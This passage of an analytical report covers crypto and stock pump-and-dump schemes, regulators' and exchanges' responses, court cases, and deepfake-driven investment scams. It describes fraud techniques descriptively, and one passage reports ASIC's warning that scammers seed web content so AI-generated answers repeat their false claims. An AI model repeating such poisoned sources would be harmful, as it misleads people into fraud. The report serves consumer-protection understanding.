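Li and colleagues objected that most of the obscured pumps were only forecasts, and accepted 28 of 400 supposed pumps on Bittrex. They also rightly criticised the measure of success. A 96-hour window contains 1,152 five-minute intervals, and the largest rise among them is likely to look impressive for any volatile coin, even without a pump. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well obscured pumps worked, and a regulator who relied on the higher count would overstate the problem several times over.

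Hamrick and colleagues found that six channels produced over 70% of the Telegram signals, so an enforcement agency would not have had to chase hundreds of organisers.

Pump groups kept operating after the boom. *Real-Time Machine Learning Detection of Telegram-Based Pump-and-Dump Schemes* (Bolz, Patsias and colleagues, 2024) found some with more than two million members and identified 2,079 past pumps. The study's program tried to pick each target in advance from 50 coins. The right coin was among its top five choices in 24 of 43 pumps, compared with about four expected from random guessing. *Don't You Know, Pump it Up! Investigating Cryptocurrency Manipulation in Telegram-Driven Activity* (2026) still found bursts of Telegram activity that coincided with suspicious trading. Organisers reveal themselves by buying early, and exchanges can see who places each order, so they should be able to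 detect pumps better than outside researchers can.

### What happened when an exchange banned pumps

On 24 November 2017 Bittrex, a US exchange, told customers that it would close the accounts of anyone who took part in pumps and notify the authorities. *Business Insider* had published an investigation of pump groups ten days earlier. No regulator had yet issued a warning about them.

Li and colleagues counted an average of 44 pumps a month on Bittrex before the ban, but only 28 in the first half of 2018, fewer than five a month. Some groups immediately cancelled pumps and asked their members which exchange to use instead. Li and colleagues found no group that successfully moved to another exchange.

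They then compared 190 coins listed on Bittrex with similar coins listed elsewhere. In the two weeks around the ban, the Bittrex coins rose about 15% more in price, and their trading volume grew about 23% more. The comparison should account for the market boom at the time, but coins good enough for Bittrex may have gained more from it anyway. A stricter test compared trading in the same coins on different exchanges. Bittrex's share grew, but the difference in volume was only 8% to 9%.

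In October 2018 the crypto exchange Yobit announced that it would pump randomly chosen coins on its own platform. None of the 210 replies on Twitter was positive, and the prices of its coins fell by 12% to 16% relative to similar ones. This suggests that ordinary traders avoid a market they know is rigged, so an exchange may gain by policing itself. But an exchange also earns a fee on every trade, including those in a pump.

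The ban reduced pumps on Bittrex, but they continued on other exchanges. Of the 412 pumps that Xu and Livshits found the following year, 211 were on Cryptopia, 112 on Yobit, 68 on Binance and only 21 on Bittrex. When a hack shut down Cryptopia in January 2019, pumps on Yobit increased again. This is clearer evidence of displacement than there was for email spam, because one exchange closed on a known date and pumps increased on another. Pump groups that move to PancakeSwap are harder to stop, because no company there can close their accounts.

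### Security or commodity?

When the token boom began, it was unclear how far US agencies' powers over tokens extended. The SEC's authority covers only securities. The CFTC can sue over fraud in commodity sales and in futures, but it had no power to license or inspect the exchanges where people bought coins. It had called bitcoin a commodity since 2015, but whether any other token was a commodity or a security depended on the facts of each case.

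On 25 July 2017 the SEC published a report on The DAO, an investment fund run by software. The DAO had raised ether worth about $150 million in 2016, before an attacker drained about a third of it. The SEC concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, but it brought no charges. It applied the Supreme Court's Howey test, which asks whether people have put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others (Reed Smith, *SEC exercises jurisdiction over initial coin offerings*, 2017). Under this approach, the "economic realities" of a sale matter, whatever its label (SEC, 2017). The SEC issued an investor bulletin on token offerings the same day as the report.

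Fraud cases followed quickly. The SEC announced a Cyber Unit in September 2017 and sued Zaslavskiy within days. But the dispute over jurisdiction continued in court. Zaslavskiy, who also faced criminal charges, argued that his tokens were currencies and that securities law did not cover them. It took until September 2018 for a federal judge to rule that a jury could find otherwise, and Zaslavskiy pleaded guilty two months later. In July 2023, two federal judges in Manhattan, ruling within three weeks of each other, still disagreed over whether tokens sold to the public through exchanges could be securities.

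Regulators took longer to act against pump groups than against token offerings. The CFTC warned the public about pump groups in February 2018, nine months after the earliest pumps in Li and colleagues' sample, and offered whistleblowers a share of the penalties if these exceeded $1 million. At about $3,000 a pump, most organisers were too small for the reward to attract informants. Hamrick and colleagues noted in 2019 that no single agency was in charge of cryptocurrencies and that regulators had yet to prosecute a crypto pump-and-dump.

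The CFTC brought its first such case in March 2021, against John McAfee, the founder of an antivirus company, and an associate. It alleged that they had secretly bought coins, recommended them to McAfee's large Twitter following and sold as prices rose, making more than $2 million. This practice is called scalping, and the SEC had prosecuted people for doing it through websites in the 1990s.

Legal uncertainty explains only part of the delay. Xu and Livshits noted that a market manipulation charge may depend on which market is involved, but a plain fraud charge does not. Federal prosecutors could use the wire fraud law, which covers lies sent electronically to get money, regardless of the type of token. Identifying the organisers was often the harder problem. They used aliases, 95% of the 412 pumps took place on exchanges based outside the US, and Li and colleagues found that the exchanges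 in their study did not require proof of identity.

### BitConnect

BitConnect, the best-known collapse of the period, does not fit the jurisdictional explanation well. It sold its own coin and invited buyers to lend the coin back, promising returns of up to 40% a month from a "trading bot". US authorities later called it a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and estimated that it took about $2 billion or more.

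Texas ordered BitConnect to stop selling in early January 2018, and North Carolina followed. On 16 January BitConnect shut its lending programme and exchange, citing the two states' orders among its reasons, and the coin lost most of its value. The SEC sued five promoters in May 2021, more than three years after the shutdown, and sued the company and its founder, Satish Kumbhani, that September.

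By January 2018 the SEC had already published the DAO report, and a promise of monthly returns from someone else's trading is close to a textbook investment contract. Two state agencies acted without further legal guidance. The SEC's delay was probably due less to legal uncertainty than to the difficulty of tracing money and people across borders. Prosecutors charged Kumbhani, an Indian citizen, in 2022 but could not find him. The leading US promoter was sentenced to 38 months in prison. In 2023 a court approved $17 million in restitution for about 800 victims, less than 1% of the money taken.

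### China and the United Kingdom

China banned token offerings without first classifying the tokens. On 4 September 2017, six weeks after the DAO report, seven agencies declared the offerings illegal public fundraising and ordered organisers to return the money. The main domestic exchanges closed to local customers within weeks.

China's ban stopped open token sales there, but exchanges could move abroad. Binance, which had opened that July, left the country and became the world's largest exchange. A year later, by Xu and Livshits's estimate, pumps on Binance produced most of the organisers' profits. Some of Binance's growth would surely have come without the ban, but a ban in one country did little for victims elsewhere.

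The UK regulated crypto advertising. From 8 October 2023, anyone promoting crypto to British consumers, even from abroad, had to be registered with or authorised by the FCA, or have an authorised firm approve the promotion, with narrow exceptions. Promotions had to carry risk warnings and could not offer bonuses for recruiting friends. First-time customers of a firm had to wait 24 hours before they could invest, a delay similar to the one the cold call rule imposed on penny stock sales.

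The British rules covered most coins, which avoided the American argument over whether they counted as securities. But an anonymous organiser on Telegram had no more reason to comply than the foreign boiler rooms had to apply for a licence. The FCA issued 146 warnings about unauthorised promoters on the first day and about 1,700 in the first year. It also got more than 900 scam websites taken down. The rules could slow purchases in legitimate firms' apps, but the FCA still had to rely mainly on warnings and website hosts to act against fraudsters.

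### The FBI's token

A pump group needs a crowd of buyers, but a token's owners can also hire a firm to fake demand by wash trading, in which the same people are on both sides of each trade. The apparent demand attracts real buyers, and the owners sell to them. Firms that do this often call themselves market makers, a term legitimate dealers also use.

To catch market makers that wash traded tokens for clients, the FBI created a company and a token called NexFundAI, with a website and an AI theme of the kind then attracting investors. Undercover agents asked market makers to trade the token. On 9 October 2024, federal prosecutors in Boston announced charges against 18 people and companies, including four market makers and the leaders of several tokens. The government seized more than $25 million in cryptocurrency and shut down bots that had been wash trading about 60 tokens.

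The operation solved two problems that had protected pump organisers, because agents knew whom they were investigating and heard the suspects explain their purpose in sales pitches. Gotbit, one of the market makers, pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit about $23 million. Portugal extradited its founder, who received eight months in prison. An undercover token works only against people who sell manipulation to strangers, so it would not catch the organiser of a Telegram group, who works for himself and has no customers.

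### Meme coins and the law in late 2026

A meme coin is a token built around a joke, a character or a passing trend. It usually has no use and no business behind it, which makes it easy to create and hard to value. On 27 February 2025, the SEC's corporation finance staff concluded in its *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* that typical meme coins are not securities. The staff applied the Howey test and found that buyers do not pool their money in an enterprise, and that any profit comes from speculation and market sentiment, not a promoter's management.

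The staff acknowledged that securities law does not protect buyers or holders of such meme coins. They added that other federal and state agencies could still act against fraud, and that calling something a meme coin would not exempt a disguised security. Hyping a coin online and getting it listed on trading platforms are the main things a pump-and-dump promoter does, but according to a footnote, promoters who mostly do these things are unlikely to meet the test.

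The SEC staff's statement that meme coins are not securities had no legal force, and SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw publicly objected to it. Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025) observed in *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities* that the statement left open who would oversee the coins. New York's financial regulator had issued its own consumer alert on them, according to WilmerHale's *The State of Meme Coin Regulation* (2025).

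The SEC issued an interpretation on 17 March 2026, which the CFTC joined (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Issues Interpretive Release on Crypto Assets Superseding 2019 Staff Framework*). It sorts tokens into five categories and replaces the SEC staff's statement on meme coins, according to the crypto news site The Defiant. Quinn Emanuel's *SEC Issues Landmark Interpretation Classifying Crypto Assets* explains that meme coins now generally count as "digital collectibles" and are not securities. The two best-known joke coins, Dogecoin and Shiba Inu, are on the SEC's list of "digital commodities", according to DLA Piper's *SEC and CFTC issue interpretive release on crypto* (2026). That category is not a security either. The Howey test still binds the courts, which could disagree with the agencies.

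Any of these coins can still fall under securities law if its issuer promises buyers profits from the issuer's own work. A seller like Zaslavskiy, who made up a property business, would therefore still face the SEC. A meme coin promoter who promises nothing, buys early and sells to the crowd probably would not. He would be left to the CFTC, where commodities law applies, and to state authorities and federal prosecutors, who have to prove that he deceived someone. The new interpretation gives promoters a reason to say as little as possible about what they are selling, just as the $5 limit on penny stocks gave them a reason to keep prices above $5.

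## Social media stock promotion and private chat groups

Shares listed on Nasdaq are clearly securities, so the people who promoted them on social media in the 2020s could not challenge the SEC's authority as crypto promoters had. They were still hard to stop, because some did not owe their followers the legal duty that a broker or adviser would, and others worked from Asia under invented names.

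The promotion takes two forms. In the first, an influencer with a large following buys a stock, praises it online and sells to the followers who then buy it. In the second, adverts draw people into private groups on WhatsApp or similar services, where a fake investment adviser tells them to buy shares in a small, often foreign, company listed on Nasdaq. These buyers place real orders through their own brokers, whereas some other chat groups send their members to fake trading platforms. They also know less about the scheme than members of a Telegram pump group, which is openly labeled as a pump.

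A lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Government described groups that make members submit screenshots to prove they bought the stock. An organiser could use these to see how much stock his victims had bought, which an email spammer could not do.

### What Twitter posts did to prices

Some of the best price evidence comes from Twitter (now X). LeCompte's *Pump-and-Dump via Twitter* summarises an event study by Thomas Renault covering October 2014 to September 2015. Renault looked at days when the number of tweets about an over-the-counter microcap suddenly jumped, and compared the stock's return with an index of Nasdaq microcaps. On average, the stocks beat the index by 6.5% on the day of the jump and trailed it by 2.5% over the next five days.

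Buyers at the end of such a day usually lost money relative to the index, though less than the typical buyer of a spammed stock. The stocks kept about four points of their gain, which suggests that some of the jumps in tweeting followed real news. People also talk about a stock because its price has just risen. Promotion would produce a partial reversal, but the average mixes promotion with ordinary excitement, so we cannot tell from it how much of the 6.5% came from manipulators.

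*Cashtag piggybacking* (2018) examined who posted nine million tweets about stocks on the five main US markets. A cashtag is a dollar sign followed by a company's ticker symbol, which Twitter users can search to find posts about the company. Coordinated groups of accounts put the cashtags of obscure stocks beside those of famous ones, so people following the famous company also saw the obscure one. Detection software classified as many as 71% of the accounts that posted suspicious tweets as bots, which are accounts run by a program. Twitter suspended 37% of them within a few months, which supports the classification, but most stayed open. The motive, promoting the obscure stocks, is inferred from the pattern of posts.

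These bots had the same weakness as email spam because their messages came from strangers, whereas influencers' followers had chosen to listen to them.

### Atlas Trading

In December 2022 US prosecutors charged eight men with a pump-and-dump that allegedly earned them at least $114 million between January 2020 and April 2022. According to the Justice Department's *Eight Men Indicted for $114 Million Securities Fraud Scheme*, they had over 1.5 million Twitter followers combined and ran Atlas Trading, a free online community for individual traders with a chat room on Discord. They posted pictures of their profits and expensive lifestyles to present themselves as skilled traders. Prosecutors alleged that their posts about the stocks were false and misleading and that they hid their plans to sell.

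The alleged profit works out at about $76 per follower. By the rough earlier estimate for China World Trade, an email spammer took in a third of a cent per message. Many people probably followed several of the men, and some buyers followed none, so the $76 is very approximate. Still, it explains why a promoter would spend years building an audience.

One defendant, Daniel Knight, pleaded guilty in March 2023. A year later, Judge Andrew Hanen dismissed the 21-count indictment against the other seven, two weeks before their trial (Marfin, 2024, *$114M Discord Stock Case Tossed Ahead Of Jury Trial*).

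Judge Hanen accepted that prosecutors had adequately alleged deception, but the criminal fraud law they used also requires a scheme to obtain the victim's money or property. In *Ciminelli* (2023), the Supreme Court had held that depriving someone of useful economic information does not meet that requirement. Hanen reasoned that the followers had bought shares on the stock market at the going price and received what they paid for. According to Quinn Emanuel, he concluded that the lies had deprived them only of accurate information, including the defendants' "true trading intentions".

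This reasoning treats the market price as fair, although prosecutors alleged that the defendants had inflated it. In May 2025, the Supreme Court undermined the reasoning on a different ground in *Kousisis*, a case about a contractor that had won state work by falsely promising to use a disadvantaged subcontractor. The Court held that it is fraud to trick someone into handing over money, even if the victim gets something of equal value in return.

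Five months later, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, restored the charges in *United States v. Constantinescu* (2025). The defendants had argued that they meant to make a profit, not to harm anyone. The judges called this "a distinction without a difference" because the alleged plan was to get money by persuading followers to buy stocks based on false information.

The appeals court had to assume that the allegations were true, and nobody has yet tested them at trial. Judge Hanen withdrew from the case, and Judge Alfred Bennett took it over. In April 2026, more than six years after the alleged scheme began, there was still no trial date, according to *Case Status*, a page by Matlock, a defendant who says he is innocent.

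### Promoters who promised nothing

Licensed brokers have legal duties to their customers, and investment advisers have them to their clients. The Atlas defendants were not charged as either, and their followers paid nothing to join the community. This mattered less because prosecutors mainly accused them of lying. A person who says he is holding a stock while he sells it can commit fraud without owing anyone a special duty. Duty becomes important when a promoter praises a stock without disclosing that he is selling it.

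Steven Gallagher's case is a better test of whether promoters can stay silent about their own selling. The SEC sued him for promoting microcap stocks to his Twitter followers while he sold his shares, which earned him more than $2.6 million. He argued that he had no duty to tell his followers he was selling. In 2023, according to the New York Law Journal, Judge Kevin Castel ruled that by choosing to tweet about stocks he owned, Gallagher had taken on a duty to tell the whole truth, including that he was selling. A jury found him liable on all 31 stocks at issue, according to Bloomberg's *Penny Stock Promoter 'Alexander Delarge' Liable to SEC for Fraud* (2025). Castel refused a new trial in June 2026 but had not yet set the penalties.

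The SEC's civil case also avoided the problem that delayed the Atlas Trading case, because civil securities fraud law requires deception in connection with a purchase or sale but not a scheme to obtain money or property. This makes it easier for the SEC to win, although a civil case can't result in a prison sentence.

In June 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted Andrew Left, an influencer who published research under the name Citron, on 13 counts and acquitted him on several others. He often bet that a stock would fall, so some of his schemes were the reverse of a pump-and-dump. In one post he claimed to be "watching ROKU from the side" when he had already bet against the streaming company Roku that morning. Prosecutors put his profit on the trade at $700,000, according to Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*.

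The Atlas defence is now narrower. Matlock argues that posts such as "holding" or "$10+ IMO" ("in my opinion") describe the trader and his hopes, and that securities fraud requires a false statement about the company or its shares. That argument is hard to reconcile with the Left and Gallagher verdicts, or with the older scalping cases. His argument that such posts are too vague to matter to a sensible investor is stronger, and a jury may have to decide it post by post. Matlock also says the government conceded in the appeals court that loudly calling a stock valuable and then selling it is not by itself a felony.

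A promoter who predicts high prices, says nothing about his own plans and warns that he may sell at any time would therefore be hard to bring a case against. Many stock spammers used a similar disclaimer in the 2000s, and it gave readers little protection.

### China Liberal Education

In the second type of scheme, prosecutors can often easily show that somebody lied, because the adviser is invented, but they have difficulty finding the people responsible. The best-documented case is China Liberal Education Holdings, a Cayman Islands company that claimed to provide education in China.

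Justice Department prosecutors alleged in *United States v. Lim Xiang Jie Cedric* (2025) that people in China posed as American investment advisers on messaging services and urged investors to buy shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. Shareholders who sued the company alleged in the *China Liberal Education Holdings complaint* (2026) that people who clicked on adverts were added to WhatsApp groups, and that the company's managers had issued millions of shares and warrants to the scammers through a sham offering.

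| Date | What happened, according to the indictment |
|---|---|
| 23 December 2024 | The stock closes at about $0.16, below Nasdaq's $1 minimum |
| 24 December | The company merges every 15 shares into one, leaving about 29 million, and the price rises above $1 |
| 31 December | It issues about 240 million new shares without telling the public |
| 14–21 January 2025 | Six defendants deposit about 48 million shares with two US brokers |
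| 22–23 January | They sell about 45 million shares for roughly $248 million |
| 27 January | The company discloses the new shares, with the price at about $7.30 |
| 29 January | A seventh defendant deposits and sells 7.3 million shares for about $56 million |
| 30 January | The stock closes at about $0.14 |

An investor who put in $1,000 at $7.30 a share had about $19 left three days later. According to the indictment, more than 600 people in the United States lost nearly everything they had invested. The defendants sold about $304 million of stock, or about half a million dollars for each of those victims. Many of the buyers must therefore have been other people, and the FBI later identified thousands of victims.

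The hidden shares made the scheme possible. In two days the defendants sold over one and a half times as many shares as the public thought existed. A trader who checked the official count would have seen a small company whose price could rise on modest demand. The seventh defendant got an average of almost $7.70 a share two days after the company had admitted in a public filing that there were nine times as many shares. The people in the WhatsApp groups were taking instructions from a supposed adviser and evidently didn't act on the filing in time.

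The Nasdaq listing helped by keeping the shares outside the penny stock rules, even at 16 cents, as one had done for Comparator Systems in the 1990s. It also made the company more credible. Tejal Shah, a former SEC official, told Bloomberg Government that trading on a big exchange gives a stock "the patina of a real company".

Unusually for this kind of fraud, most of the money was still in the United States when the scheme ended. On 23 January one of the brokers barred four of the defendants from selling more of the stock. Prosecutors allege that over the next six days those four placed and immediately cancelled more than 2,500 orders to buy a total of 56 million shares, to make demand look stronger than it was. The government began seizing their accounts on 10 February, 11 days after the crash.

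According to the indictment, the government seized about $159 million at the broker that had stepped in, or 91% of the defendants' proceeds there. It seized $55 million at the other broker, about 43% of the proceeds, and one man there who had sold $48 million of stock had only $72,842 left in his account. The seizures at the second broker came 18 days later, on 28 February. Prosecutors did not say why the results differed, but the first broker's early restriction and the earlier seizure there probably both helped.

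In total, the government seized about $214 million, roughly 70% of the sales, whereas BitConnect's victims were awarded less than 1% of what they lost. The government charged the seven men with wire fraud and securities fraud on 20 March 2025. A court had forfeited the money by May, and a compensation fund opened in February 2026, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Department of Justice Announces Compensation Process for Victims*. All seven defendants, who lived in Malaysia and Taiwan, were still at large.

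Money in a brokerage account can move quickly, as the Ostin Technology case shows. The Justice Department accused a co-chief executive of the Chinese company and a financial adviser of a scheme that made over $100 million between April and June 2025. The group allegedly obtained shares through sham transactions and sold them during a social media campaign. By the time the indictment became public, the government had seized nearly $10 million, less than a tenth of the alleged proceeds.

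### The response in 2025 and 2026

The SEC announced a Cross-Border Task Force on 5 September 2025. Its first priority was possible manipulation and other violations involving foreign companies, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Announces Formation of Cross-Border Task Force to Combat Fraud* (2025). The task force would also examine auditors, underwriters and other gatekeepers who help these companies reach American investors. The SEC had set up specialised teams for penny stocks in 1988 and for the internet in 1998, and in the 1990s it had pressed clearing brokers to take more responsibility.

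Within weeks the SEC returned to trading suspensions, which it had used against email spam in Operation Spamalot. By late February 2026 it had suspended trading in 14 companies with headquarters in Asia, starting with the marketing company QMMM and Smart Digital Group. The SEC had already used suspensions against social media promotion in February 2021, when it halted trading in more than 20 penny stocks, according to The Irish Times' *How cultish social media accounts fuel trading in penny stocks*. Those stocks had traded over the counter, while the 14 Asia-based companies traded on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange.

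Cooley's *What Foreign Issuers Should Know About SEC Trading Suspensions* (2026) compares the 14 suspended companies. Twelve went public in 2025 and two in 2024. Each raised only $5 million to $15 million, and 13 priced their shares at $4. Charming Medical rose from $4 to $29.36 within ten days of its offering. QMMM traded between $1 and $4 for a year, then jumped to $207 and, within a week, fell to $71. The SEC suspended trading in some of the companies while the price was still climbing, and in others after the peak, when the promoters had probably sold some of their shares.

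In its orders, the SEC blamed "unknown persons" on social media and did not accuse the companies, all 14 of which denied taking part. Some may be innocent, but the China Liberal and Ostin cases show why regulators are suspicious. In both cases, the sellers allegedly got their shares from the company. Running a pump-and-dump requires a large supply of cheap stock, and somebody close to a newly listed company is often the easiest source.

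Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange can keep a stock frozen after the SEC's suspension ends. Nasdaq said its halts would last until a company had fully answered its questions. All 14 stocks were still frozen on 27 April 2026, which for QMMM was nearly seven months after the SEC's order. These halts had no end date, whereas Operation Spamalot stopped shareholders from selling for two weeks.

Investors in Charming Medical and Smart Digital have sued the companies' directors, auditors and underwriters. The plaintiffs argue that the companies should have warned them about the risk of manipulation.

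Nasdaq also changed its listing rules, which is the part of the response with the least direct precedent.

| Date | Change | Closest earlier measure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nasdaq may refuse a company whose shares outsiders could manipulate | Stricter Nasdaq entry standards, 1997 |
| May 2026 | Companies operating mainly in China must raise at least $25 million | None aimed at one country |
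| June 2026 | Nasdaq may delist a company after an SEC suspension | Paperwork needed to resume quotations after a suspension |
| July 2026 | A listed company must be worth at least $5 million (on hold) | The size tests in the penny stock definition |

The first change, which took effect on 19 December 2025, lets Nasdaq act before anyone has done anything wrong (Dunshee, 2026). The June rule works similarly after a suspension. Nasdaq can remove a company that meets every numerical standard if it thinks delisting is necessary to protect investors, according to PolicyRisk's *Nasdaq Speeds Delistings for SEC-Suspended Stocks*. When it proposed the rule, Nasdaq said it would use this power even if it found no link between the company and the manipulators. It argued that a stock that strangers can manipulate may have too few shares and investors to belong on the exchange.

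The $25 million minimum covers Hong Kong and Macau as well as mainland China. The SEC noted that about 70% of the cases Nasdaq referred for enforcement between August 2022 and April 2025 involved China-based companies, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Approves Nasdaq's $25 Million IPO Requirement for China-Based Companies* (2026). Chinese companies made up less than 10% of Nasdaq's listings, according to the Federal Register. Referrals partly reflect where Nasdaq's staff look, but the gap is too large to be explained by that alone.

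According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Setting Minimum Listing Threshold for China-Based Issuers*, the rule also covers companies that reach Nasdaq by merging with a listed company or moving from another market. Otherwise, promoters could have used these routes to avoid the minimum.

None of the 14 suspended companies raised $25 million, but only six had headquarters in mainland China or Hong Kong. Five were in Singapore, and Indonesia, Malaysia and Japan had one each. Promoters who now find it harder to list a Chinese company could list a Singaporean one instead, much as penny stock brokers raised their prices past $5. Nasdaq could prevent this by using its new power to refuse such listings.

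The $5 million rule is harsher because Nasdaq suspends and delists a company that falls below the threshold without giving it time to recover, according to Goodwin's *SEC Approves Nasdaq's New $5 Million Market Value Continued Listing Requirement* (2026). SEC staff approved the rule on the agency's behalf, but it went on hold while the commissioners considered whether to review that decision, according to Manatt's *SEC Approves Nasdaq's New $5 Million MVLS Continued Listing Standard*. The rule would not have caught China Liberal, which was worth about $70 million on paper at 16 cents a share, before its reverse split.

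There are few results to judge so far. The number of suspensions was 14 in late February 2026 and still 14 two months later. Promoters may have stopped targeting these companies or moved to others, or the SEC may have been suspending fewer stocks. The agency filed 456 enforcement actions in the year to September 2025, 22% fewer than a year earlier, according to Cooley (2026), but that total can't be used to judge the task force, which existed for less than a month of that period.

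## Deepfake endorsements and fake AI trading platforms

The WhatsApp groups that promoted China Liberal sent their members to buy real shares. Fake trading platforms also find victims through social media adverts, which often show a politician or celebrity recommending the investment. Fraudsters used celebrities' faces this way before deepfakes let them make the celebrities appear to speak as well. In 2019 they put the face of Pavel Durov, Telegram's founder, on Facebook adverts for a token that Telegram was supposedly about to launch, according to The Next Web's *Russian Facebook hit with fake Telegram token ads using Pavel Durov's face* (2019).

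### From advert to refused withdrawal

"Karen", a 61-year-old former police officer from Belfast, told her story to the British consumer organisation Which?. Cavaglieri (2025), in *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease*, describes how she lost £2,350:

1. In February 2025 she saw a Facebook advert in which the prime minister, Keir Starmer, and the broadcaster Piers Morgan seemed to discuss investment bonds. Later that day a second video showed Martin Lewis, a well-known money-saving expert, promoting the same bonds.
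2. She took both for genuine news and entered her contact details.
3. Within days two polite "bond traders" phoned. They offered to manage a crypto investment for about a week, after which she could withdraw any profit. She paid each of them about $250 by credit card.
4. They talked her through opening an account at Crypto.com, a genuine exchange, and another at something called Crypto-onchain. They also had her install AnyDesk, a program that lets someone else use a device remotely.
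5. They told her she could not withdraw even her own money until she had transferred another £2,000. Through AnyDesk they had learned that this was all she had. She was sobbing on the phone, and she sent it.
6. They urged her to take out a loan. At that point she contacted her bank and the police.

The deepfakes only had to get her to fill in a form, and callers then persuaded her to transfer money. Her bank warned her about scams when she made the transfers. It covered her losses only after Which? took up the case.

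Other victims see a fake news page before they reach the form. In July 2025 Which? found Facebook adverts leading to a fake BBC story, with a transcript and video of a television interview in which Lewis seemed to recommend "Ashvale Cryptics". The adverts stayed up for two days. One man lost more than £162,000 after reading what he thought was a BBC article on Yahoo. He phoned the company, and its staff encouraged him to take out loans, playing on his wish to support his disabled daughter at university.

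The callers or chat hosts then stay in touch, sometimes for hours a day, according to the Australian Federal Police. One victim in Tasmania gave police 5,000 screenshots of the conversation.

The SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025) against Morocoin and its partners describes what happens once investors' money is on a platform. It alleges that some of the adverts used deepfake videos of prominent financial professionals, which would make the scheme AI-enabled as well as AI-themed.

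One investor handed $50,000 in cash to a courier and believed that it had grown to about $300,000. Another believed that his $1 million had grown to $28 million. That $1 million included a fake loan of about 215,000 digital dollars from the platform. The loan was a way to extract more money, because investors who wanted to withdraw first had to repay it with money from outside the platform, and the repayment would seem small to someone who thought his account held $28 million.

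The platforms also announced that the SEC was investigating them and would freeze every account for about three years. They gave customers ten days to withdraw their money and offered faster withdrawals for a fee. According to the SEC, nobody who repaid a loan or paid a fee could withdraw their money, and most of the losses came from the fake token sales and these charges. Some platforms pay out small profits to build trust, so an early withdrawal may succeed.

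The Australian Federal Police say it is not uncommon for the original fraud to turn into a recovery scam, in which someone offers to get the money back for victims who may still believe the investment was real.

### What the deepfake changes

Between 2022 and early 2024, a campaign branded Quantum AI ran deepfakes of politicians and celebrities on Facebook and Instagram. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Doctored footage and hijacked accounts* (2024) found 321 British adverts labelled as covering social or political issues. They had up to 1.2 million views and cost between £15,000 and £31,000, or roughly one to three pence a view. The media research firm Fenimore Harper, cited by Cavaglieri, counted over 250 fake Starmer adverts in one month. They cost £21,000 and reached up to 891,834 people, or about 2.4p per person.

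At that price, scammers recover the cost of the adverts if one person in 100,000 loses as much as Karen did. Victims reached online told Which? they had lost £11,865 on average, and at that figure one victim in half a million is enough. As with email, dealing with the people who respond costs more than reaching them.

None of these figures shows whether a talking deepfake persuades more people than Durov's photograph did. The evidence is clearer that the technology helps fraudsters work in many countries at once. The makers of one Starmer advert took a real speech about energy that he gave in Scotland and changed his words. The same campaign doctored footage from broadcasters in at least eight European countries. The British adverts presented the scheme as a government initiative, while an EU version used Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and led to a website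 promising €300 a day for every €300 invested. Fraudsters can also change the face quickly. Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, says scammers there choose their celebrities to fit the news.

The adverts also gain credibility from the accounts that post them. The Quantum AI campaign seems to have hijacked verified Facebook pages, including those of politicians and political organisations in Bolivia, India, Mexico and Brazil. One advert that Which? found came from an account that had not posted since 2021. Morgan Stanley's name had given the Sprechers' statements credibility in a similar way.

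Platforms show adverts to selected users, so the person in the video may never see it. The British television presenter Ben Fogle complained that people who looked for the articles about him could not find them, according to *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans* by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. One victim, whose calls with scammers appeared in a huge leak of recordings, said the scam began with a video of Fogle trading, but Fogle's lawyers never found the footage. Stock spam, by contrast, reached thousands of inboxes, where researchers could collect it.

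### A web search that confirms the offer

People who doubt an advert are likely to look the company up, and fraudsters prepare for this. ASIC (2026) describes how they invent a brand, attach unusual words or phrases to it, and publish news articles, reviews, adverts and websites that support one another. Because the brand is new, a search for it may find little except the fraudsters' own pages, so this method can deceive people careful enough to check.

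*An AI investment scam journey*, a guide on ASIC's consumer website Moneysmart, adds that scammers design their material to appear in AI-generated answers too. A chatbot that summarises the web could repeat the false claims without showing how weak its sources are.

Fake reviews used to be easier to spot. Which?'s *Social media deepfakes promote sham Quantum AI investment scheme* examined a Facebook page with 69 positive reviews. All but one contained no words, and 64 had appeared on the same day. Generative AI can write 69 reviews in different styles at almost no cost. ASIC (2025) found that website templates and ready-made chatbots also let scammers launch a convincing trading platform within minutes, with live price charts from genuine providers.

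ASIC removed more than 19,400 online scams in the year to June 2026, but that total does not separate AI-made pages from the rest, so it gives little indication of how many of the scams depend on AI.

ASIC tells investors to look up a firm's licence, and warns that scammers quote the licence numbers of real businesses. In the US, fraudsters have also put false information into official records. The SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026) announced lawsuits against 38 supposed investment advisers that had filed as "exempt reporting advisers", a category that reports to the SEC without registering. They allegedly gave addresses in Colorado where they had no presence, phone numbers that were dead or belonged to others, and auditors that appear in no public register. Before the SEC took the filings down, an investor checking one of these firms could have found it on the SEC's website. Few members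 of the public would know that an exempt filing is not a licence.

### How many frauds involve AI?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). Investment fraud made up a fifth of these complaints but $632 million of the losses. According to the City of London Police, which leads on fraud nationally, British reports in which victims named AI as a factor rose from 193 in the financial year 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, and losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. These reports cover every kind of fraud, although investment fraud was the largest group.

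Both counts are small compared with the totals for investment fraud. The British total covers calendar year 2025 and comes from the City of London Police (2026).

| | Mentioning AI | All investment fraud | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US complaints, 2025 | 4,356 | 72,984 | 6% |
| US losses, 2025 | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7% |
| UK reports | 956 (all fraud) | 34,673 | Under 3% |
| UK losses | £9.6 million (all fraud) | £879.8 million | About 1% |

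These shares could be far too low. A deepfake works only if the victim believes it is real, and a victim who never learns otherwise has no reason to mention AI. One person in the British reports found out only later, from warnings that the celebrity video was probably AI-made. Victims are even less likely to notice that a caller's script or a company's website was AI-generated.

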